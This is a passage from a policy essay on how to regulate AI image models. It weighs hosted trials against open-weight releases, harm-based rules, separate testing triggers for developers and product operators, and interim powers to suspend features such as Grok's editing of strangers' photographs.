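Hosting a model before publishing its weights lets the developer see how people misuse it while the weights can still be withheld. A hosted trial will reveal common misuse better than rare misuse. If one user in 10 million would try to build a weapon, a trial with 100,000 users would have about a 1% chance of including such a user. A hosted trial therefore can't replace testing modified versions of the model for the most dangerous abilities.

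Duties on websites that distribute models apply after release. These websites can remove models of real people and check new uploads. Removal makes a model harder for newcomers to find, but Civitai's ban showed that it does little about people who already have it. Overly broad rules could also drive out researchers who share altered models to study safety.

### Harm and reach, weights, or both

Some people want rules based on harm and reach, regardless of whether a model's weights are open. They argue that the victim's injury is the same whether the picture came from Grok or from an app running Qwen. Such a rule would have covered Grok's image editing without penalising the developer of an open model for another company's careless product. It would also remain useful if open models caught up completely with closed ones. The EU's ban comes close to this approach, at least for nudity. Reach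 can't be the only test, because the rules must also cover small sites whose only purpose is abuse. The undressing sites in Indicator's audit together had 6.3 million EU visits in October, far below the 45 million monthly users at which the Digital Services Act's strictest duties begin.

The argument for stricter rules on open weights is that regulators can't undo a mistaken release. If they wrongly allow a hosted feature, they can order changes later and fine the company, but a fine won't remove copies of released weights that could help someone build a biological weapon. Regulators with limited staff should therefore spend their time on the decision they can't reverse. Özcan and colleagues call each new release without better safeguards an "uncontrolled experiment on the public".

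This argument is convincing for a model with such abilities, but acting on it would not have helped the women whose pictures people altered on X. Being able to correct a mistake is also less useful when the correction takes a year. And a national rule can't stop foreign developers from publishing weights. The strongest open models are Chinese, so an American or European rule might delay domestic releases while people download models from abroad.

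Regulating both open weights and hosted products fits the evidence better, provided each rule has its own trigger. A developer would have to test modified versions of a model with dangerous hacking or biological abilities before publishing its weights. A product operator would have to test any feature on the short list, introduce it in stages and state in advance what would make it stop the rollout. A company that neither published such weights nor offered a listed feature would face no new duties, which partly answers the concern that safety rules favour large companies.

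The best objection to doing both is that regulators haven't enforced existing rules. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs another law when X could leave Grok out of three risk reports. A new duty to review features would also fail if a company could ignore it and wait years for a decision. Regulators would need a quick interim power of the kind Griffiths proposed, limited to the feature in question and open to prompt appeal. With that power, Ofcom could have suspended Grok's editing of strangers' photographs in early January without blocking the rest of Grok.

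Separate triggers would also settle who is responsible when an undressing site runs on an open model. Alibaba would be responsible for how it tested Qwen before release, and the site's operator for how the site uses it. Many operators are hard to find, but Mantzarlis reports that their sites depend on companies such as Cloudflare and Google, which regulators can reach.
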